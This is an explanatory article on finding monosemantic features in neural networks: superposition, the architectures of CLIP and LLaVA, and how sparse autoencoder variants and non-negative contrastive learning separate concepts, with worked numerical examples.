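# Monosemantic features in language and vision models, and how the methods extend to vision-language models

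## Neurons, features and the two kinds of vision-language model

A monosemantic feature is a part of a neural network's internal activity that stands for one concept, such as a floppy ear or the colour red. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for these features because a network's raw internals are long lists of unlabelled numbers. They developed most of their methods on networks that handle a single modality (kind of input), either images or text. Vision-language models handle both. Some match photographs with captions and others answer written questions about a picture, but in both kinds a concept like "dog" can enter as pixels or as a word. Researchers are much less certain whether the methods still pick out one concept at a time in these models, and whether the models represent a dog in a photograph and a dog in a sentence with one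 feature or two.

### Neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation vector, and a neuron is one position in that list. If a layer has 512 neurons, each input's activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

The easiest way to read such a space would be neuron by neuron, and sometimes this works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle, and a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog faces. They also discussed neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers optimised images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts,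 with no visual element common to all of them.

A neuron like 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to follow because the ambiguity multiplies with each connection. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can tell from the weight which of these matter. Vision-language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron in CLIP, a model described below, that fires for both cellphones and rulers.

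Olah and colleagues therefore proposed a different unit, the direction. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. The dot product of an input's activation vector with these weights (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the input expresses the direction. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. "Feature" here means a direction that researchers take to represent a concept, so a feature can be monosemantic even if no neuron is.

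### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that made it popular. Suppose that concept $i$ is present in an input with strength $x_i$ and has the direction $W_i$. The activation vector is then the sum

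$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

A feature's strength may depend on the pixels or words in a very complicated way, but the step from strengths to activation vector is linear. It is reasonable to expect this because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron there can detect any direction in a single step. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, gave early support for this idea. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

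It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that one well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on one test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false. Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception.

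Whether researchers find a concept in a model also depends on how they define it. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They trained linear probes (classifiers that can only take weighted sums of the activations) to read the board from the model's activations. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate when classifying them as "mine" or "yours", because the model represented the board linearly in terms of whose turn it was.

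Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind must specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They add that reading a concept off the activations does not prove that later layers use it; proving that requires an intervention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. Claims about vision-language models need additional care because nearly all the cases in the survey's table of findings come from language models, and the one image model there, DINOv2, is among the counterexamples.

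### Superposition: more concepts than neurons

Networks often don't give each concept its own neuron, although they could do so even if concepts are directions. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a dedicated car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron, and the car signal was spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by representing the features as overlapping directions.

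A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a layer can store still grows exponentially with $n$ even if a linear operation must be able to recover each one.

When one concept is active, every direction that overlaps with its direction also becomes slightly active, which is called interference. Whether the overlap is worthwhile despite this interference depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each concept appears. A piano, for example, is absent from most photographs and sentences.

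A case with two neurons and three concepts shows the whole mechanism. Put "dog", "car" and "piano" at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the plane of the two neurons:

$$W_{\text{dog}} = (1,\ 0), \quad W_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_{\text{piano}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If the three concepts have strengths $d$, $c$ and $p$, the first neuron's value is $d - 0.5c - 0.5p$ and the second's is $0.87c - 0.87p$. The first neuron therefore responds to all three concepts and the second to two. Rotating the triangle cannot make either neuron respond to only one concept, because the directions of the other two would both have to be perpendicular to that neuron's axis. They would then lie on one line, which is impossible for directions 120 degrees apart.

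To read a concept back, take the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction:

| Present, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Dog" reading | "Car" reading | "Piano" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Piano | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

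Networks commonly apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to the readings recovers a concept perfectly when it appears alone. When two concepts are present, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and nothing is left. If each concept independently appears in one input out of a hundred, two or more appear together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third concept with little added error. If each appears in half of all inputs, two or more appear together half the time, and it would be better to use two neurons that each represent a single concept.

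Elhage and colleagues tested whether training actually produces such arrangements. They made up inputs of $n$ concepts, each of which was zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to squeeze these values into $m$ neurons and then rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimised the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, with each concept weighted by an importance $I_i$. The researchers varied the sparsity and the importances, then looked at the columns of $W$, which are the directions the network had learned.

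With five concepts, two neurons and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never did this. At every sparsity it kept only as many concepts as it had neurons. The reason shows in a simplified form of the loss for that linear version:

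$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term falls as the network represents more concepts, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear network, representing an extra concept always raises the second term by at least as much as it lowers the first. The ReLU changes the second term because, when only one concept is active, a negative overlap produces a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. All the overlaps in the triangle above equal −0.5, so they add nothing to the second term when only one concept is active.

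The triangle also turned up in larger runs. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality as the share of a dimension it has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. For the triangle this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and three features at 2/3 each use up exactly two neurons. In networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 neurons, the values clustered at a few fractions, among them 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. When the concepts were not independent, the network tended to keep those that occur together at right angles, and to set those that never occur together against each other. This fits the cars that InceptionV1 keeps among its dog neurons, if one grants that cars and dogs seldom fill the same patch of a photograph.

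In a further variant, with ten concepts and five neurons, the researchers also applied the ReLU to the neurons themselves. Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, each neuron's axis has a special status, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means. (Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for such layers; here it means any coordinate of an activation vector.) With the same training procedure, whether neurons were monosemantic depended on how often concepts were active in the data. When concepts were active in at least half of the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. Between about 20 and 50%, three neurons stayed monosemantic while the other two shared three concepts. At 8% and below, every neuron was polysemantic.

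These are very small networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They suspected that the neat polygons were partly an artifact of the set-up. The tradeoff between interference and capacity seems more robust. A later toy study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), used 1,000 concepts of unequal frequency and found that the frequent ones tend to be better represented. Most concepts were either almost fully represented or almost absent. The study also found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes how much superposition occurs. If real models behave similarly, a search for features will miss some rare concepts because the model never stored them.

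### CLIP: two encoders and a matching game

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a dual-encoder model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector. In the versions most relevant here, it is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. A separate text encoder reads the caption and outputs its top-layer activations at the end-of-text token. The two encoders share no weights, and their output vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. CLIP therefore uses a separate learned matrix for each encoder to map its output into a joint embedding space, then scales each resulting vector to length one. The dot product of an image vector and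 a text vector is then the cosine of the angle between them, and it measures how well the image and text match.

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs. Call the image vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and the text vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, so that $u_i$ belongs with $v_i$, and let $s_{ij} = e^{t}\,u_i\cdot v_j$, where $e^t$ is a multiplier that the model learns. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

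The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contains over a billion wrong pairings to push apart. They first tried training a model to predict the caption word by word, but dropped it because it learned much more slowly.

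Cosines run only from −1 to 1, so without the multiplier, a caption with a cosine of 1 would be favored over one with a cosine of −1 by odds of only about 7 to 1. That is too small a margin when there are thousands of other captions. Radford and colleagues let the multiplier grow to at most 100. At 100, a caption whose cosine with the image is just 0.1 higher than another's is favored by about 22,000 to 1. The loss can therefore be low even if an image and its caption are not close together, as long as every other caption is slightly farther from the image.

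The resulting model can classify pictures without being trained for that task. It embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one nearest to the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of that classifier's 1.28 million training images. CLIP also probably uses superposition. Radford and colleagues gathered its training data with 500,000 search queries, while the base-size text encoder is 512 neurons wide. This doesn't prove superposition, but it is hard to see how each concept could have its own neuron.

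### LLaVA: from image encoder to language model

Unlike CLIP, a generative vision-language model generates text. The usual example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA is no longer a strong model, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents it as the minimal template: an image encoder, a language model and a shallow connection between the two.

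The image encoder is CLIP's own vision transformer. LLaVA does not use the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. It takes the whole grid of patch vectors from around the encoder's last layer, before the step into the joint embedding space, and it leaves out CLIP's text encoder altogether. A component called the projector then converts each patch vector into the size of vector that the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA the projector is one matrix:

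$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the patch vectors and $H_v$ the resulting image tokens. These enter the language model, Vicuna, in one sequence with the word embeddings of the user's question. From there on the model treats the two alike, and it writes its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the answer so far.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model would produce the caption when it received the image tokens. In the second, they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The image encoder stayed fixed in both stages, so it has the same features as CLIP's vision transformer.

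Interpretability work often uses the successor, LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. Each image is split into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 576 image tokens. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter version as a 24-layer image encoder joined to a 32-layer language model.

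### One concept, two routes

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active units. The directions it finds depend on the activations it is trained on. A language model receives "dog" only as text, and an image classifier receives it only as pixels. A vision-language model can receive it in either form, so researchers must choose which activations to train the autoencoder on.

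CLIP processes images and text in separate networks. Neuron 300 of the image encoder is unrelated to neuron 300 of the text encoder, so directions from one have no meaning in the other. The encoders share coordinates only in the joint embedding space, and even there the loss compares similarities and doesn't require a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" to have the same vector. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap.

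LLaVA looks more promising because text and images enter the same language model and share its activation space, but they get there differently. The word "dog" is looked up in an embedding table and takes up one or two positions in the sequence. A pictured dog passes through some two dozen layers of image processing and a projector, and takes up dozens of positions. Liu and colleagues trained that projector so that the language model would produce the right text, which doesn't require the image token for a dog's head to resemble the embedding of any word. A short question about a picture also comes with 576 image tokens and perhaps a dozen text tokens, so if a tool samples activations evenly, most of its training data will come from the picture.

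The evidence for what a feature means also differs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* notes that an image can activate a neuron by itself, whereas a word's meaning is usually clear only from the sentence around it. A researcher can look at the sixteen photographs that most activate a feature and quickly see that they all show koalas. The same check for text requires reading sixteen passages, and if a feature responds to both images and text, the researcher also has to judge whether the photographs and passages are about the same thing.

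## How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position in the list, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. If a network stores concepts in superposition and only a few are active at a time, a description of an activation vector that uses as few directions as possible may list the concepts present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the 1990s, when Mallat and Zhang described signals as sparse sums from an oversized dictionary, and Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from data.

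### From activations to a code and back

Researchers first choose one layer of a trained network, run many inputs through the network and save the layer's activation vectors. The network stays fixed from then on. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used ImageNet photographs as inputs to CLIP's image encoder. The researchers saved one vector per photograph at each of several layers, from an extra token that represents the whole picture. Gao and colleagues ran text through GPT-2 and GPT-4 and saved a vector for every token.

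Call an activation vector $h$, with $n$ entries. The SAE subtracts a learned bias $b$, multiplies the result by an encoder matrix, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that leaves few entries above zero:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The bias $b$ can represent what all the activation vectors have in common, so the latents only have to describe how inputs differ. Some versions omit the second bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. The result $z$ is the code, and its $m$ entries are the latents. The ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 8, a layer of 512 neurons gets 4,096 latents.

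The decoder is linear:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b = b + z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots+z_md_m$$

The columns $d_i$ of the decoder matrix are the latents' directions, and together they form the dictionary. Apart from the bias, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the network's own activations are the same kind of sum, with concepts in place of latents.

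Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The procedure needs no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained SAE. L0 is the number of nonzero latents per input, averaged over inputs. R-squared is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

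$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. At a fixed dictionary size the two numbers pull against each other, because fewer active latents generally means a worse reconstruction.

A latent that stops activating on any input is dead. It is unlikely to recover by itself, because it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The cut-off is a convention that varies between papers. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 or 1,000 training steps, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took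 no countermeasures, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Two countermeasures brought the share of dead latents down to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The first was to start training with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. The second was an auxiliary loss, which uses the dead latents with the highest readings to reconstruct the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to rebuild. Training adds their error to the main loss with a small weight. This gives dead latents a gradient again and moves them toward whatever the other latents fail to capture.

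### Three concepts, encoded by hand

In the earlier example, two neurons hold "dog", "car" and "piano" as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions. It has three latents, its encoder and decoder both use the three directions, its biases are zero and its activation function is ReLU.

A photograph with only a dog, at strength 1, has the activation vector $(1,\ 0)$. As before, only the dog's reading is nonzero after the ReLU, so the code is $(1,0,0)$, which gives the concept and its strength exactly. The decoder then returns the original vector, $(1,\ 0)$.

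With a dog and a car, both at strength 1, the activation vector is $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the code is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$. The decoder returns

$$\hat h = 0.5\,(1,\ 0)+0.5\,(-0.5,\ 0.87) = (0.25,\ 0.43)$$

This reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. The error comes from interference in the encoder, where each concept lowers the other's reading. The decoder would have reconstructed the input perfectly from the code $(1,1,0)$.

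Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the codes for the pair, but a dog alone would then get a code of 2 instead of 1. Which error matters more depends on how sparse the concepts are. If each concept independently appears in one photograph out of a hundred, it appears alone 99 times as often as it appears with the other. The best single scaling factor for the encoder is then about 1.003, and the SAE is almost exact on nearly every input. If each concept appears in half of all photographs, it appears alone as often as it appears with the other. The best factor is then 1.2, which gives incorrect codes for both single concepts (1.2) and pairs (0.6). A single layer of dot products can therefore separate overlapping concepts only to the extent that they rarely occur together.

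### Deciding which latents are active

The simplest SAE combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' values. The number of active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps and so gives training no gradient to follow. The L1 penalty does give a gradient, but it also makes the latents' values too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the photograph with only a dog, the loss for a code of $z$ is $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best code for the dog is therefore 0.9 instead of 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that an SAE could also halve the penalty without activating fewer latents or changing the reconstruction, by halving all its codes and doubling the length of all its decoder directions. Researchers commonly prevent this by fixing every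 direction at length one.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in real SAEs. They kept the encoder's choice of active latents and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage.

Their preferred remedy was TopK, an activation function from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and researchers can choose L0 directly. In the same test, the values in TopK codes showed no tendency to be too low. TopK SAEs also reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew. Correcting the values of the ReLU codes closed only part of that gap, so shrinkage wasn't the only problem with ReLU SAEs.

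One drawback of TopK is that every input gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street. The SAE also depends on the value of $k$ used in training. As Gao and colleagues raised $k$ after training, reconstruction improved slightly and then became much worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once largely removed this problem but made reconstruction slightly worse at the original $k$.

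Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed TopK's fixed count of $k$ active latents per input. For a batch of $B$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest latent values in the whole batch. With $k=1$ and a batch of two photographs, one blank and one with a dog and a car, both active latents can come from the second photograph. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains the difference mathematically. Under TopK, another latent must reduce reconstruction error by a minimum amount to be activated, and that minimum varies from input to input. Under BatchTopK, the minimum is the same for the whole batch. The trained BatchTopK SAEs activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

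After training, a researcher may want to look at a single input, which is awkward if its code depends on the rest of the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They take the smallest positive value that survived selection in each batch, average these values over a number of batches, and set everything below the average to zero. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both language models they tried, but they did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and the CLIP experiments used it with $k=20$.

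JumpReLU, the variant that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed, learns a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a latent's value is 1 when its concept is present but sometimes reaches 0.2 when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the 0.2 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes the false positive but also reduces the value for the present concept to 0.8. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 removes the false positive and leaves that value at 1.

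The penalty in JumpReLU SAEs is the count of active latents itself. Training a threshold $\theta_i$ on a count seems impossible, because a tiny change in the threshold usually alters nothing for any one input. Averaged over many inputs, however, a tiny change does switch a few latents off, and the average loss has a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

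Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's reading before the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often readings fall at the threshold. $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that switching the latent off at the threshold would add, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it would remove. The threshold rises while the removed penalty is larger than the added error, and it settles where the two are equal. In practice, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this gradient from inputs with readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

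On Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found mixed results when comparing JumpReLU with BatchTopK. BatchTopK did better on GPT-2. It also reconstructed activations more accurately on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but in two of three settings that model predicted text better when its activations were replaced by JumpReLU's reconstructions. The main inconvenience of JumpReLU is that researchers cannot set L0 directly, so they have to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and pick one near the sparsity they want. JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than some older designs do. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

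### Nested dictionaries

All of these activation functions treat the dictionary as a flat list, but concepts often come in levels, as a comma is a kind of punctuation mark. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that this causes as a dictionary grows. In the first, a latent for punctuation marks may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to interpret, but no latent for punctuation in general remains. The second and worse problem is absorption, in which the general latent remains but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent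 did not activate on "Lily", because a new latent specific to "Lily" did so instead. Training for sparsity favours one active latent over two, and the direction for "Lily" can also carry the meaning "female".

Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes only the reconstruction term. Researchers choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$, and the first $m_1$ latents must rebuild the activation vector on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on:

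$$L = \sum_{j}\Big\lVert h-\Big(b+\sum_{i\le m_j}z_id_i\Big)\Big\rVert^2$$

With 4,096 latents and the proportions used in the CLIP experiments, the group sizes are 256, 768, 1,792 and 4,096. If the latent for female words is number 100 and the one for "Lily" is number 3,000, the training loss now increases when latent 100 doesn't activate on "Lily". The first three reconstructions can't use latent 3,000, so without latent 100 they would lack the information that the word is female. This protection only works if the general latent belongs to a smaller group than the specific one.

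In an artificial test where specific features always appeared with their general feature, an ordinary SAE's latent for the general feature switched off whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE's extra constraints make reconstruction slightly worse. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, R-squared on CLIP was about 2 or 3 points lower at equal dictionary size.

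The practical benefit of nesting is less certain. Bussmann and colleagues reported better results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify inputs by a known concept. In a more recent comparison, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), probing with a single latent was about 77% accurate for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not ensure that the same useful features reappear across training runs.

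### Matching pursuit

The other variants all calculate every latent's reading from the same vector in one step, which is why the dog and the car spoiled each other's readings in the example. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced that single step with matching pursuit, the algorithm that Mallat and Zhang had published in 1993. It starts with the whole activation vector (minus the bias) as the residual $r$, and then repeats three operations:

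1. Find the direction $d_j$ that has the largest dot product with $r$.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's value $z_j$.
3. Subtract the same amount of $d_j$ from $r$.

For the photograph with a dog and a car, "dog" and "car" tie at 0.5 in the first round. If the algorithm takes "dog", it subtracts half of the dog direction, which leaves a residual of $(0,\ 0.87)$. The residual's dot product with "car" is 0.75, up from 0.5, because part of the dog direction is gone. After four rounds, the code is 0.88 for the dog and 0.94 for the car, and the residual is about 11% of the original length. More rounds bring both values arbitrarily close to 1, whereas the ReLU encoder leaves both at 0.5.

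After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to capture something else. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies, where the direction for a specific concept is often perpendicular to that of its general concept. They tested this on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree, with 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific ones each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but pushed the directions of sibling concepts apart, which distorted their true similarity. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity between siblings, but it too failed when siblings overlapped strongly.

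On four image encoders, including CLIP, this SAE had a higher R-squared than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Researchers can also stop after any number of rounds without retraining, because an extra round never increases the error. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), other SAEs offer no such guarantee. However, the method is slower, because each round compares the residual with the dictionary again. It is also greedy, so it can correct an early choice only by adding to it later. Costa and colleagues say that they did not intend it to be better than other SAEs in general, and that it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy.

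### Training a network for sparse features

Every SAE analyzes a trained network without changing it. Another approach is to train the network itself so that its neurons are sparse and monosemantic. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for image encoders. Ordinary contrastive learning on images resembles CLIP's training without the captions. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in two ways, and trains the encoder $f$ to give copies of the same photograph similar vectors and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones.

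The loss depends only on dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so individual neurons have no fixed meaning. Suppose an encoder gives dogs the vector $(1,0)$ and cars the vector $(0,1)$, so that each neuron stands for one concept. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ for dogs and $(-0.71,\ 0.71)$ for cars. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the loss is the same, so training does not favor either version.

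Wang and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring every output to be zero or positive, which they achieve by adding a ReLU at the end of the encoder. One version of their loss is

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^-))^2\big],\qquad f_+(x)\ge 0$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are copies of the same photograph and $x^-$ comes from an independently drawn one. The rotated cars would need a value of −0.71, which the constraint forbids. The only rearrangement still open to the dogs and cars is to swap the two neurons, and that doesn't affect whether each one is monosemantic. The constraint also produces sparsity. When no value is negative, the products of two vectors' entries can't cancel out, so a dot product of zero requires that no neuron be active for both photographs.

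The argument works only if some photographs show one concept alone. If every photograph were a fairly even mixture of dog and car, all the vectors would lie well inside the positive quadrant and would stay there after a small rotation. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons, if the copies in a pair behave like independent draws from the same hidden class and each class has at least one example that belongs to no other class. Each neuron's value is then proportional to the probability that the photograph belongs to that neuron's class. The altered copies determine these classes, which may be finer than the concepts people have in mind.

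In experiments, about 90% of the outputs were zero for any given photograph. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, a simple classifier reached 68.9% accuracy with the non-negative features and 66.8% with ordinary ones. Accuracy with the non-negative features stayed at 68.9% when Wang and colleagues used only the 512 most active of the 2,048. They also measured how much information each feature carries that the others lack. The best non-negative feature scored about eight times as high as the best ordinary one, but the averages over all features were practically equal. This method also produces dead units, and in one case 86 out of 512 were never active. The larger drawback for interpretability is that the method produces a new encoder, so it doesn't explain an existing one, such as the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA.

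### What the objective leaves open

The SAE loss contains no term for monosemanticity. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and researchers hope that each of these latents will stand for one concept. Bussmann and colleagues call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability", and the three-direction example shows why. Suppose the SAE has six latents instead of three, one for each concept and one for each pair. The direction of a pair lies midway between the directions of its members, so the six directions form a hexagon. With TopK and $k=1$, a single latent perfectly reconstructs every photograph that shows one or two of the concepts at strength 1. This SAE can't be improved on L0 or R-squared, and it outperforms the one with three latents, which reconstructed pairs at half length. But its "dog" latent doesn't activate when a car or a piano is also present.

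Bussmann and colleagues call such merging feature composition. In their example, an SAE learns a single latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE with infinitely many latents and $k=1$, which could have a latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly but reveal nothing about the network's concepts.

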